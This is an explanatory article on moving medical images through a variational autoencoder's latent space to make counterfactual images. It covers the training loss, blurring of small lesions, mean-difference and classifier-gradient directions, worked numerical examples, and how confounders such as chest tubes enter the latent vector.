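# Moving medical images through a variational autoencoder's latent space to show what a model has learned about disease

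## Background: variational autoencoders, classifiers and counterfactual images

A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, one that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and one that rebuilds the image from that list. Medical imaging researchers use these models to alter scans. They encode a patient's image, shift the numbers in a direction associated with a disease, and decode the result to show roughly how the scan might look with more or less of the disease. One way to find the direction is to subtract the average list for healthy images from the average for diseased ones. Readers then take the altered image as evidence of what a model, often a separate diagnostic network, has learned. Whether it is good evidence depends partly on what information the autoencoder keeps from the scan.

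### Encoder, decoder and latent code

The encoder E takes the pixels of an image x and outputs a list of numbers z, called the latent code. The decoder D takes a code and outputs an image. Passing an image through both networks gives its reconstruction, D(E(x)). The latent space is the set of all possible codes, and each image's code is a point in it.

Because the code is much smaller than the image, the networks have to exploit what scans have in common instead of copying pixels. Nearly every chest X-ray, for example, contains two lungs and a heart in about the same places. Code sizes vary widely. *Interpretable Prediction of Lymph Node Metastasis in Rectal Cancer MRI* (2025) describes a model that encodes each small patch of an MRI scan as 20 numbers. *MedVAE* (Varma, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of medical autoencoders that can turn an X-ray of 1024 × 1024 pixels into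 a grid of 128 × 128 numbers. The grid is still a rough map of the image, while the list of 20 numbers has to describe the patch as a whole. Nobody assigns the entries a meaning in advance, so if some direction in the latent space corresponds to heart size, researchers have to find it after training.

### The training objective

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational form of the autoencoder. For each entry of the code, their encoder outputs two numbers, a mean μ and a spread σ. During training, the program draws the code at random around the mean, as z = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, spread 1). The decoder must then rebuild the image from this noisy code. With the usual assumptions for greyscale images, training adjusts both networks to make the following sum small:

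loss(x) = ½ ‖x − D(z)‖² + ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of the image and those of its reconstruction. The right-hand term is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it pulls the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to the image toward a standard normal distribution.

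A code entry with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the KL term, but it gives the decoder only noise, with no information about the image. An entry with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 gives fairly precise information about the image and adds about 3.8 to the KL term. Training therefore tends to keep a detail in the code only if the detail lowers the reconstruction error by more than it raises the KL term. Designers often weight the KL term to shift this balance.

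Both terms of the loss come from a single derivation. Averaged over the noise, the negative of the loss is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the image. The bound falls below the true value by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and the exact distribution given the image. Kingma and Welling's later tutorial, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), points out that raising the bound therefore improves both the model of the images and the encoder.

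The KL term also matters for moving codes through the latent space. Without it, according to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the model could give each image its own narrow, distant point, which leaves a "fractured" latent space. A small step from a patient's code could then land where the decoder has had no training. The KL term packs the codes around the origin and makes their clouds overlap, so points between them are more likely to decode into something that looks like a scan.

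After training, the noise is no longer needed, and researchers normally use the mean μ of the encoder's distribution (its "posterior") as the image's code. *Generative Quantum Machine Learning Methods for Cancer Detection using Augmented Datasets* (2026), for example, does this with 16-number codes. Drawing a random code instead would give a slightly different reconstruction each time, and a comparison of the images before and after a shift would mix that noise with the intended change. The noise would mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of images, but not for a single patient, so E(x) stands for the mean.

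### Why reconstructions blur, and what happens to a small lesion

Reconstructions from variational autoencoders usually look soft, largely because of the squared error. Many slightly different images share nearly the same code, but the decoder can return only one image for it. Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *AVAE*, show that the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the images that could have produced the code. They give the example of a sharp border between black and white whose position the code records only approximately. The best value for each pixel is then the probability that it lies on the white side, so the border becomes a gradual ramp. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) describes the same effect as "averaging all likely locations of details".

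Squared error is also higher when a sharp detail is in the wrong place than when it is missing. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) note in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* that shifting an image slightly can produce a large pixel-wise error, even though a person would barely notice the shift. Suppose the decoder draws a small nodule sharply but beside its true position. The squared error is then twice what it would be if the decoder had left the nodule out, because the reconstruction both lacks the real nodule and contains an invented one.

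The nodule is also small, so omitting it adds little to the error. In a chest X-ray of 256 × 256 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a nodule ten pixels across covers about 80 pixels. If it differs from the surrounding lung by 0.1, omitting it adds 80 × 0.1², or 0.8, to the squared error. Getting the brightness of the whole image wrong by 0.01, which hardly anyone would see, adds about 6.6. Bredell, Flouris and colleagues (2023) argue more generally, in *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders*, that most of the energy in natural images is in broad, slowly varying patterns, so those patterns dominate the error and fine detail contributes little. *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to programs that outline lesions. When a loss adds up errors point by point, a lesion's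 influence on training is proportional to its size.

Medical work supports this, at least for strong compression. The lymph-node model with 20 numbers kept the main structures, and oncologists confirmed that it preserved size, shape and uneven texture, but it blurred some smaller details. *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026) reports that heavy compression discarded the fine blood vessels and tissue texture that doctors need for diagnosis. *Representation learning from OCT images* (2026), a review of work on retinal scans, calls the smoothness of these models a significant drawback for the same reason.

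Changing the training loss can reduce blur. Larsen and colleagues replaced the pixel-wise error with a comparison of features inside a second network, trained to tell real images from generated ones, and got sharper faces. MedVAE uses similar losses. Three radiologists compared 50 chest X-rays showing fractures with their reconstructions and rated the preservation of diagnostic features on a scale from −2 to 2. MedVAE scored 2.8 points higher than bicubic interpolation, an ordinary way of shrinking and enlarging a picture. This is a weak baseline, since interpolation blurs badly at these ratios. The tested versions of MedVAE also keep at least 65,000 numbers for an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, so the result is little evidence of how well a code of 20 numbers would work. According to *UniMedVL* (2025), overall scores for image quality can miss the loss of small lesions, although its own autoencoder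 kept such features visible in a few selected cases. *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography* (2026) reports that diagnostic performance is maintained with faithful reconstructions and falls with less faithful ones.

If the decoder cannot generate a small nodule, changing the latent code will not make one appear. The absence of a lesion from an altered image is therefore poor evidence that the lesion does not affect the classifier's output.

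### Heatmaps and counterfactual images

A diagnostic classifier is another network, f, which takes an image and outputs a number, such as the estimated probability that the heart is enlarged, with no explanation. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) uses the term "post hoc" for methods that extract an explanation from such a model after training. The survey puts heatmaps and counterfactual explanations in separate categories.

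A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most affect the classifier's output. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, review the weaknesses of heatmaps, some of which merely trace edges or fail to mark the features the classifier uses. They also applied a test from earlier research to a chest X-ray classifier. Starting at the output end, they replaced the weights in its layers with random ones and recomputed the maps. Guided backpropagation, a popular method, still produced a very similar map when a significant part of the network was random, so its maps cannot reveal much about what the classifier had learned.

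Even an accurate heatmap gives only a location. Colour over the heart could mean that the classifier is responding to the heart's size, its brightness or a pacemaker lead that crosses it. In pneumothorax, where air has collected around a lung, colour over the upper chest could mean that the classifier is responding to the edge of the collapsed lung or to the tube that a doctor inserted to drain the air. Doctors would trust the classifier only if it was responding to the lung's edge.

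A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change in an image for the classifier to give a different output. It takes the form of another image or a short animation in which, for example, the heart enlarges while the rest of the chest stays the same. It can show both where the image changes and how. Cohen and colleagues consider this especially useful for predictions such as death within five years, where nobody knows beforehand which feature should matter.

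Changing the pixels directly does not work, because following the classifier's gradient pixel by pixel produces an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but flips the output. Making the change in the latent space avoids most of this problem, because the result has to be something the decoder can draw. Cohen and colleagues moved the latent code in the direction that raised the classifier's output. They used a plain autoencoder, so the variational form is helpful but not strictly necessary. They acknowledge that a decoder with too little range will misrepresent the features that the classifier uses. The word "counterfactual" also overstates what the method shows. The image shows how a picture changes along some direction in the latent space, but the procedure does not establish what the disease would do to the patient's body.

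### Three questions for one image

People use counterfactual images to study how the two groups of images differ, what the autoencoder encodes, or what the classifier uses, often without saying which.

Suppose that in some hospital most X-rays with a pneumothorax also show a chest tube. The tube is then a confounder, a feature that is more common in one class and so affects any comparison between the classes. If the classifier relies on the tube, the tube is also a shortcut. Whether a tube appears in the altered image depends on the autoencoder, which tends to blur thin lines whose position varies from patient to patient. The altered image can therefore show a real difference in tubes between the groups even if the classifier ignores tubes, and it can lack a tube even if the classifier relies on nothing else.

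The mean-difference vector, which is the difference between two average codes, depends only on the autoencoder and the labels. Replacing or removing the diagnostic classifier would not change any image made with this vector, so these images alone cannot be evidence about the classifier, and claims about it need a separate test. A method that follows the classifier's gradient does depend on the classifier, but the decoder still produces its images.

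Two comparisons by Cohen and colleagues help separate these influences. In the first, they kept the autoencoder fixed and changed the classifier. For an enlarged heart, one classifier appeared to rely mostly on the right side of the heart and another on both sides. Since the autoencoder was the same, this difference must come from the classifiers. In the second, they kept the classifier and the patient's image fixed and changed the size of the autoencoder's code. A large code produced scattered spots of change around the heart, a smaller one made the whole heart grow and shrink, and a very small one lost the ribs. The researchers judged both comparisons by eye on a few examples, so the results show that each component can affect the image, but not how much each usually does.

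### The chest X-ray collections

Much of the evidence comes from three large public collections. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) contains 108,948 frontal images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the group later expanded it to 112,120 images with labels for 14 findings. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains 224,316 images of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital, also with 14 labels. The third collection, MIMIC-CXR, comes from a hospital in Boston.

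In all three, software extracted most of the labels from the radiologists' written reports. The NIH program searched for disease names and tried to discard those the radiologist had ruled out or only suspected. When Wang and colleagues checked it against reports that people had annotated, it found 91% of the labels, and 90% of the labels it assigned were correct. It found only 40% of the masses, but the check included just 15. CheXpert's software adds an "uncertain" label, which is almost twice as common as a positive label for consolidation (filling of the lung's air spaces). Radiologists labelled only small parts of these collections directly. One radiologist drew boxes around findings in 983 NIH images, and panels labelled CheXpert's validation and test sets of 200 and 500 studies.

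These labels determine which images are averaged together. Random labeling errors mostly shrink the difference between the "diseased" and "normal" groups, while systematic errors, such as routinely leaving out old, stable findings, can change which features the difference contains. There are also many confounders. For example, one of CheXpert's 14 labels, "Support Devices", marks hardware rather than disease and is positive in 56% of the training studies.

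## How the difference between two class averages moves an image toward a disease

The method needs a trained autoencoder, a collection of labelled images and one patient's scan. After the images are sorted into two groups by label, the remaining steps are averaging, subtracting and adding. The encoder and decoder stay fixed, and the method does not use the diagnostic classifier.

### The procedure

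1. Run every labelled image through the encoder, which gives one latent code per image.
2. Average the codes of the abnormal images, entry by entry, to get the mean code m₁. Do the same with the normal images to get m₀.
3. Subtract the normal mean from the abnormal one. The result, v = m₁ − m₀, is the mean-difference vector.
4. Encode the patient's image to get z = E(x).
5. Pick several step sizes α, such as 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and compute z + αv for each.
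6. Decode the new codes. The images D(z + αv), in order of α, form a traversal.
7. Subtract the reconstruction D(z) from each decoded image. The resulting difference image shows which pixels became brighter or darker, and by how much.

A negative α moves the code the other way, which removes the abnormality. For a patient with an enlarged heart, the image at α = −1 is a guess at how the same chest would look with a normal-sized heart. A negative step from an already normal scan is less useful, because it moves the code past the normal group, where the training data may include few real scans. Cohen and colleagues, who used a different direction, thought diseases showed most clearly in image series that removed them.

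The same v can change different pixels in different patients because the decoder is nonlinear. If the decoder works well, the heart grows where the patient's heart is, even if the patient stood slightly off-centre. *Fusing multimodal neuroimaging data with a variational autoencoder* (2021) describes a variant that decodes the average code of people with schizophrenia and the average code of healthy controls, then subtracts one image from the other. This gives a single image of the group difference, D(m₁) − D(m₀), but doesn't estimate how any one person's scan would change.

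The result also depends on which images count as normal. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (Maksudov, Curran and Mileo, 2025), which applies a related method to chest X-rays, takes its comparison images from all studies without the target label. These images can show other diseases, so a vector for an enlarged heart made this way compares enlarged hearts with everything else in the hospital's collection rather than with healthy chests alone.

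Small groups make v noisy. Suppose a code has 100 entries, each varying independently within a group with a standard deviation of 1. With 250 images in each group, the random error in v has a length of about 0.9, which would be serious if the true difference between the means had a length of 1 or 2. With 10,000 images in each group, the error falls to about 0.14.

### Why the comparison starts from the reconstruction

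It is tempting to subtract the patient's original image in step 7, since that is the real scan. The difference would then have two parts:

D(z + αv) − x = [D(z + αv) − D(z)] + [D(z) − x]

The left bracket is the effect of the shift, and the right bracket is the reconstruction error, which is present even at α = 0. An autoencoder that softens the edges of the ribs would make those edges appear in every difference image, whatever the disease.

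The mistake is most harmful when the step is supposed to remove a lesion. Suppose a scan shows a small nodule that the decoder cannot reproduce. The decoded image at α = −1 has no nodule, so comparing it with the original would show a change where the nodule was. A reader would conclude that the step had removed the disease, although the nodule was already missing from the reconstruction.

Cohen and colleagues measured change from the model's reconstruction of the image. They combined a whole traversal into a single map by taking the largest absolute change at each pixel. Unlike a signed difference image, this map doesn't show whether a pixel became brighter or darker. Maksudov and colleagues borrowed much of this approach but measured change from the original image, so their maps include reconstruction error.

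The same applies to a classifier's output. Cohen and colleagues ran three chest X-ray classifiers on original images and on unshifted reconstructions. Reconstruction alone lowered the output by an average of 0.12 for images with a positive label and 0.04 for those with a negative label. For one classifier, it lowered the mean output for effusion (fluid around the lung) from 0.54 to 0.32 on positive images. Measuring the effect of a step therefore requires comparing f(D(z + αv)) with f(D(z)). Comparing f(D(z + αv)) with f(x) would wrongly attribute to a negative step a drop that the autoencoder caused.

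### A worked example

Real codes have from about a dozen to many thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the mean code of the normal images be (0.2, −0.1) and that of the abnormal images (1.0, 0.5). Then

v = (1.0 − 0.2, 0.5 − (−0.1)) = (0.8, 0.6)

This vector happens to have length 1. If a patient without the disease has the code (−0.1, 0.4), then at α = 1 the code becomes (−0.1 + 0.8, 0.4 + 0.6) = (0.7, 1.0).

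The new code differs from the abnormal mean exactly as the original code differed from the normal mean: it is 0.3 below in the first entry and 0.5 above in the second. The method keeps these differences to try to change the disease while keeping the person the same. The differences are preserved exactly in the codes, but the person's other features are preserved only roughly, if at all, in the decoded images.

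The patient's code crosses from the normal side to the abnormal side at the plane midway between the two means (a line when codes have two entries). It reaches the plane when its dot product with v, the sum of the products of matching entries, equals the midpoint's. The midpoint is (0.6, 0.2), so its dot product is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.60. The patient's starts at 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.16. Raising α by 1 adds v·v = 1 to the dot product, so the code reaches the plane at α = (0.60 − 0.16) / 1 = 0.44.

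| α | Code | Dot product with v | Position along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.1) | −0.34 | Out past the normal mean, which is at 0.10 |
| 0 | (−0.1, 0.4) | 0.16 | Close to the normal mean |
| 0.44 | (0.252, 0.664) | 0.60 | Midway between the means |
| 1 | (0.7, 1.0) | 1.16 | Just past the abnormal mean, which is at 1.10 |
| 2 | (1.5, 1.6) | 2.16 | As far past the abnormal mean as the two means are apart, and slightly more |

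Removal works the same way. A patient with the disease whose code is (0.9, 0.9) moves to (0.1, 0.3) at α = −1.

The image doesn't have to change in any special way at α = 0.44. A diagnostic classifier's prediction may switch at a smaller or larger α, or not at all if the classifier relies on something that v leaves unchanged.

### From smiles to scans

The idea came from work on language, where researchers represented words as lists of numbers and found that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a list very close to the one for "queen". Others then found directions for eyeglasses and smiles in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. A plain GAN has no encoder, so researchers had no direct way to start from a given photograph.

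In 2015, Larsen and colleagues combined a variational autoencoder with a GAN. They trained it on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, but did not use the labels in training. Afterwards they encoded all the photographs and, for each attribute, subtracted the mean code of the faces without it from the mean code of the faces with it. They called the result a visual attribute vector. When they added the vector for bangs to a face's code, the new hair in the decoded image matched the person's own in colour and texture. Their evidence was a set of example pictures, and they warned that the method would have trouble with attributes that usually occur together.

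*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) used the same subtraction to make a "smile vector" that could add or remove a smile. White also tested such vectors as classifiers, using the dot product of each face's code with the vector to decide whether the face had the attribute. Across the 40 CelebA attributes, accuracy averaged 86% with codes from a variational autoencoder and 84% with codes from a GAN that had an encoder. The best supervised system in the comparison averaged 87%.

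The average accuracy somewhat overstates how well the rule works, because many of the attributes are rare. A program that called nobody bald would be right about nearly everyone, which makes White's 98% for baldness less impressive. Smiling and an open mouth are a fairer test because each applies to 48% of the faces. The autoencoder's vectors scored 87% and 78% on these, which is still good for a direction made from two averages with no further training.

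A high score means that v separates the two groups of codes, but it does not show that adding v produces a convincing smile. The score of a shifted code cannot confirm that the shift worked either, because adding αv raises the dot product by α(v·v) regardless of what the decoded image looks like.

Medical researchers adopted the procedure with little change. *Variational Autoencoders for Feature Exploration and Malignancy Prediction of Lung Lesions* (Keel, Quyn and colleagues, 2023) computes the average direction between lesions with and without a feature, then adds multiples of it to the code of a new lesion. *Latent space arithmetic on data embeddings from healthy multi-tissue human RNA-seq* applies the same arithmetic to measurements of gene activity rather than images, with a vector from controls to patients for each of 25 disease studies.

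### How far to move

Without rescaling v, α = 1 moves the patient's image by the difference between the two group averages, so 0 to 1 is a natural starting range. Some researchers rescale their vector to length 1, and others use directions with different lengths. Maksudov and colleagues used a step size of 10, and Cohen and colleagues let their search run to −1000. These values depend on the vector and the autoencoder, so readers cannot compare them between papers.

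A step that is too small leaves no visible change, while Cohen and colleagues warn that one that is too large distorts the image until it no longer represents the disease. They aimed for a range of steps over which the classifier's output fell by 30% at one end and rose by 5% at the other. To find the lower end, their program reduced the step size by 10 at a time and stopped if the output began to rise again. The same search would work for α. The classifier's output would then determine how far the image moves along v, but not the direction of v.

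The distortion arises because the code has left the region where the decoder had training examples. The KL term pulls the codes of training images toward a standard normal distribution, and White considers codes drawn at random from such a distribution with 100 dimensions. The square of a code's length is the sum of 100 squared entries, each equal to 1 on average, so the length is close to 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Nearly all the codes therefore lie in a thin shell of radius about 10 around the origin.

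A straight line between two such codes passes inside the shell. At the midpoint, each entry is the average of two independent draws, which halves its variance, so the length is about √50, or 7. That is more than four standard deviations below the usual length, and the decoder was rarely trained on codes this short. White's examples from a GAN show weak images in the middle of straight paths.

Class averages are an extreme case of this. Averaging thousands of codes cancels most of what is particular to each image, so m₀ and m₁ can lie much closer to the origin than any real code. Images decoded directly from them are therefore likely to look blurred and generic. The mean-difference method avoids this problem at the start because it begins at a real patient's code and uses the averages only for the direction.

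For paths between two codes, White recommends spherical linear interpolation, or "slerp", which follows an arc instead of a straight line:

slerp(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] b

θ is the angle between codes a and b, and t runs from 0 to 1. Two random codes with 100 entries are nearly perpendicular, so at the midpoint each gets a weight of about 0.71 instead of 0.5, which brings the length back to 10.

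Moving along v is a different problem, because only the starting code is known to be good. One could take an arc from z to z + αv, but it would end at the same z + αv. The length of that end point follows from

‖z + αv‖² = ‖z‖² + 2α(z·v) + α²‖v‖²

If a code has length 10 and v is perpendicular to it with length 3, the new code at α = 1 has length 10.4, well within the shell. At α = 3 its length is 13.5, almost five spreads too long. Shrinking it back to length 10 would multiply every entry by 0.74, which would also weaken the features specific to this patient.

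A code of the right length can still fall in a "dead zone" that no training image occupies. White points out that these can arise because designers often give a model more dimensions than it needs. The figure of 10 is for random draws, whereas the codes E(x) that researchers use are means without the added noise, so they are usually shorter, and much shorter if many entries carry no information.

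A better check is to compare the point with the codes of real scans that the autoencoder did not see in training. White suggests storing many such codes and looking up the ones nearest to any point of interest. For a counterfactual image, this would show whether any of those scans, preferably one from a patient with the disease, has a code near z + αv. If none does, the decoder is extrapolating.

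### Other directions that come from labels or edited images

Two versions of the same images can replace the two groups. White made a vector for blur by running a large set of photographs through a blur filter, encoding both versions and subtracting the means. An earlier vector, made from CelebA's blur labels, had also changed the brightness when White used it to sharpen faces. The new vector avoided this because both sets showed the same faces in the same light.

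*Towards disease-aware image editing of chest X-rays* (2021) computes a direction from a single pair of X-rays. The researchers enlarged the heart in one X-ray by hand in Photoshop, then took the difference between the codes of the edited and original images, E(I*) − E(I), and rescaled it to length 1. Differences in age, build and hospital equipment cannot affect this direction because both images show the same person on the same occasion. However, it depends on that one patient and on the editor's idea of an enlarged heart. Neither of these matched directions is affected by a classifier.

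A concept activation vector uses the same labels as v but in another way. One trains a linear classifier on the codes,

s(z) = w·z + b,

so that s is positive for images with the disease and negative for the rest. The boundary is the set of codes where s(z) = 0. The vector w is perpendicular to it, and the new code is z + αw. *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025) uses this construction on brain MRI scans, where adding a multiple of w is meant to add features of Alzheimer's disease and subtracting it to remove them. Maksudov and colleagues trained each of their vectors on 250 X-rays with a finding and 250 without, and also tried averages of several vectors.

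The direction w is usually not the same as v. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, describe the difference as one between two regressions. A linear classifier predicts the label from the code. One can instead predict the code from the label, separately for each entry, and the solution is

h = cov(code, label) / var(label)

With only two classes, h points along the difference of the class means, so it has the same direction as v.

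In the worked example, suppose that within each class the first entry has a variance of 0.25, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. If the codes follow normal distributions, the best linear classifier divides each difference between the means by that entry's variance, which gives w = (0.8 / 0.25, 0.6 / 1) = (3.2, 0.6). It gives the second entry little weight because that entry is noisy, which helps it tell the groups apart. But a step along w therefore hardly changes the second entry, even though the groups differ in it by three quarters as much as in the first.

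The linear classifier is a new model, trained on the autoencoder's codes and the human labels, so this kind of concept activation vector does not depend on the classifier under study. Researchers originally used concept activation vectors to probe a diagnostic network, computing them from the activations of one of its own layers instead of an autoencoder's codes. Those vectors do depend on the network, but an ordinary classifier has no decoder to turn the shifted activations into an image.

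### Directions that follow the classifier

Latent Shift, the method of Cohen and colleagues, takes its direction from the classifier under study:

z_λ = z + λ ∂f(D(z))/∂z

The derivative has one number per code entry, which measures how fast the classifier's output rises as that entry increases. The program computes it by decoding z, running the classifier on the reconstruction and tracing each entry's effect through both networks. By the chain rule, the derivative combines the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel with how much the code entry changes that pixel through the decoder, so features that the decoder cannot draw contribute nothing.

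Unlike v, this direction differs from patient to patient. Finding it takes no labels beyond those used to train the classifier, but does require access to the classifier's internal calculations. The program computes the derivative once, at the patient's starting code, and follows a straight line from there. The classifier's output is sure to rise only for small steps, since its response may be quite different further along the line. A large λ can therefore fail to raise the output even before the image becomes distorted.

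The alternative is to keep using the classifier along the way. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) describes searching the latent space of a medical variational autoencoder for a code that decodes to an image that the classifier labels as normal but that stays close to the patient's. The path can bend, but every patient requires a new search.

A network can also learn to make the step. In query-based latent space traversal, or qLST, a user asks for a particular output q from the classifier, such as a probability of 0.8, and the trained network g proposes a change to the code:

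z′ = z + g(z, q)

Training adjusts g to lower the sum of two penalties. The first is the mismatch between q and the classifier's actual output, f(D(z′)). The second is the squared difference between D(z′) and the unshifted reconstruction, which discourages needless changes. The developers built the method for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The classifier under study influences every step, but only through the training of g, so a new classifier requires training g again. Each diagnosis also needs its own g.

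### Solving for the step with a formula

If the classifier is linear in the latent space, simple algebra gives the exact step and there is nothing to search for. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, built such a classifier into the autoencoder and trained the two together. For counterfactuals, the model treats the codes of each class as normally distributed, with different means but the same variances Σ. The log-odds of the disease are then

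f(z) = w·z + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

A user who wants a probability p sets δ = log(p / (1 − p)). For any direction d that is not parallel to the boundary, the new code is

z′ = z + κd, with κ = (δ − w·z − b) / (w·d)

Haselhoff and colleagues offer two "local" choices of d, which change the patient's code as little as possible. For ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest route is along d = w. If we instead measure distance in each entry relative to its spread, so that a large change in a highly variable entry counts as small, the shortest route is along d = Σw. Multiplying out Σw gives m₁ − m₀, the mean-difference vector v. Under these assumptions, moving along v therefore changes the model's answer with the smallest change to the code, by this second measure.

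Their "global" choice of direction moves a patient's code z straight toward the mean of the other class, so d = m₁ − z for a normal patient. At κ = 1, every normal patient's code becomes m₁, which retains nothing specific to the individual. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2025) uses similar straight paths but gives each class several centres, so that patients' codes can move toward different typical examples of the class.

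The worked example shows how the routes differ. With variances of 0.25 and 1 and equally common classes, w is (3.2, 0.6) and b is −2.04. The patient at (−0.1, 0.4) then has log-odds of −2.12, or a probability of about 0.11. To reach 0.5, the patient moves to one of these codes:

- (0.54, 0.52) along w
- (0.48, 0.84) along v
- (0.55, 0.46) toward the abnormal mean

The step along v is now 0.73 instead of 0.44. The direction is unchanged, but this classifier uses the variances, so its boundary is tilted relative to the midway plane.

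The formula gives the new code exactly the requested probability, but the decoded image may have a different one because encoding it again may not return the same code. Haselhoff and colleagues added a training penalty to reduce this mismatch, then compared requested with actual probabilities on CelebA faces. The correlation was 0.82 for steps along Σw and 0.89 for the global route, but the global route's images were blurrier, and their squared difference from the starting photograph was about six times as large. These tests used digits and faces, not medical images.

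A GdVAE generates counterfactuals using only its built-in classifier. They explain that model's predictions well, but a hospital's separate diagnostic network has no influence on them.

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) offers a way to connect the formula to an outside classifier. The method first trains a linear probe to imitate the classifier from the latent codes. It then moves the code along a chosen direction d by

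z′ = z − 2 (w·z) / (w·d) d

where w now stands for the probe's weights. Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives w·z′ = −w·z, so the probe's score keeps its size and changes sign. The classifier under study enters this calculation only through its imitation. Whether its own answer also flips depends on how good the imitation is and on what the decoder makes of the new code, so one still has to run the classifier on the decoded image.

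## What theory says the difference of averages contains

The difference between the two groups' average codes, v, contains every feature that differs on average between the groups, whether or not the disease causes it. Some algebra shows how much of each feature v contains, and why a classifier may rely on quite different features.

### Confounders in the vector

Suppose that each image's code is a sum:

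z = c + a·y + b·u + noise

Here y is 1 for an image with the disease and 0 for one without. Likewise, u is 1 if the image shows a confounder, such as a chest tube, and 0 if it does not. The vector a is what the disease adds to the code, b is what the tube adds, and c is the average code of patients with neither. The noise covers everything else about the patient and, by assumption, averages to zero in both groups. If a share p₁ of the diseased images and a share p₀ of the normal ones show a tube, then

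m₁ = c + a + p₁b

m₀ = c + p₀b

v = m₁ − m₀ = a + (p₁ − p₀)b

If tubes appear in 60% of the diseased images and 10% of the normal ones, then v = a + 0.5b. Suppose a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 3), where the first entry represents the disease and the second the tube. Then v = (1, 1.5), so its tube component is larger than its disease component. Collecting more images would not fix this, because the 0.5 is a real difference between the groups, not a sampling error.

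A normal patient without a tube, at (0, 0), moves to (1, 1.5) at α = 1. Real images have a second entry near 0 or 3, so 1.5 corresponds to half a tube, which the decoder may draw as a faint line. At α = 2 the tube is complete, but the patient has twice the usual amount of disease. A patient who already had a tube reaches 4.5 in the second entry at α = 1, well outside the range of real images.

A confounder could plausibly outweigh the disease like this. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained concept activation vectors inside a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The linear classifiers behind the vectors recognised confounders such as rulers and dark image corners with 80–90% accuracy, but recognised the features dermatologists look for with only 60–75% accuracy, perhaps because the confounders are visually simpler.

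The coefficient p₁ − p₀ can also be negative, and the vector then removes the feature. If the "normal" group for an enlarged heart includes many patients with pneumonia, moving toward the enlarged heart will partly remove the signs of pneumonia. A feature that is equally common in both groups cancels, even if most images have it. This may explain why Haselhoff and colleagues got female-looking faces when they moved a code all the way to their model's average "smiling" code, but saw no such bias when they moved it along the difference between the class means. If both averages looked female, the subtraction would have removed the bias.

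Confounding also makes the vectors for different features resemble each other. If the two groups in the example are equally large, 86% of the images with a tube show the disease, compared with 31% of those without. A vector made from the tube labels would therefore be b + 0.55a, or (0.55, 3). The true directions a and b are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. The cosine similarity between the tube vector and v is 0.92, where 1 means the same direction.

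Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated the effect with synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. When colour and shape were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the vectors became slightly similar, and when red and triangle always occurred together, they were almost the same. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues found similar overlaps in CelebA face images, using vectors that point along the difference of class averages. The vectors for smiling, high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth were nearly alike, and adding a necktie to a face could also add a mustache. Language models have the same problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that a difference of means can capture a preference for one answer label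 instead of the reasoning it was meant to isolate.

### Comparing like with like

If someone has recorded which images show a tube, the remedy is to compare diseased and normal images separately among those with a tube and those without. Setting c to zero, the average codes in the example are:

| | No tube | Tube | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (1, 1.8) |
| Normal | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 0.3) |
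| Difference | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1.5) |

Within each stratum (the images with a tube, or those without), b appears in both averages and cancels, which leaves a. Any weighted average of the two differences is also a. One can also fit each code entry to the disease and tube labels together and use the disease label's coefficient. This works better for a confounder such as age, which would otherwise need many narrow bands.

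Stratifying makes the estimate noisier. In the earlier example with 250 images in each group, only 25 of the normal images would show a tube, and giving the two strata equal weight would raise the random error in v from about 0.9 to about 1.2. Stratifying also becomes impractical with many confounders, since ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 strata. If every diseased patient has a tube and no normal patient does, no stratum contains both groups. Then v = a + b, and the data are not enough to separate a from b.

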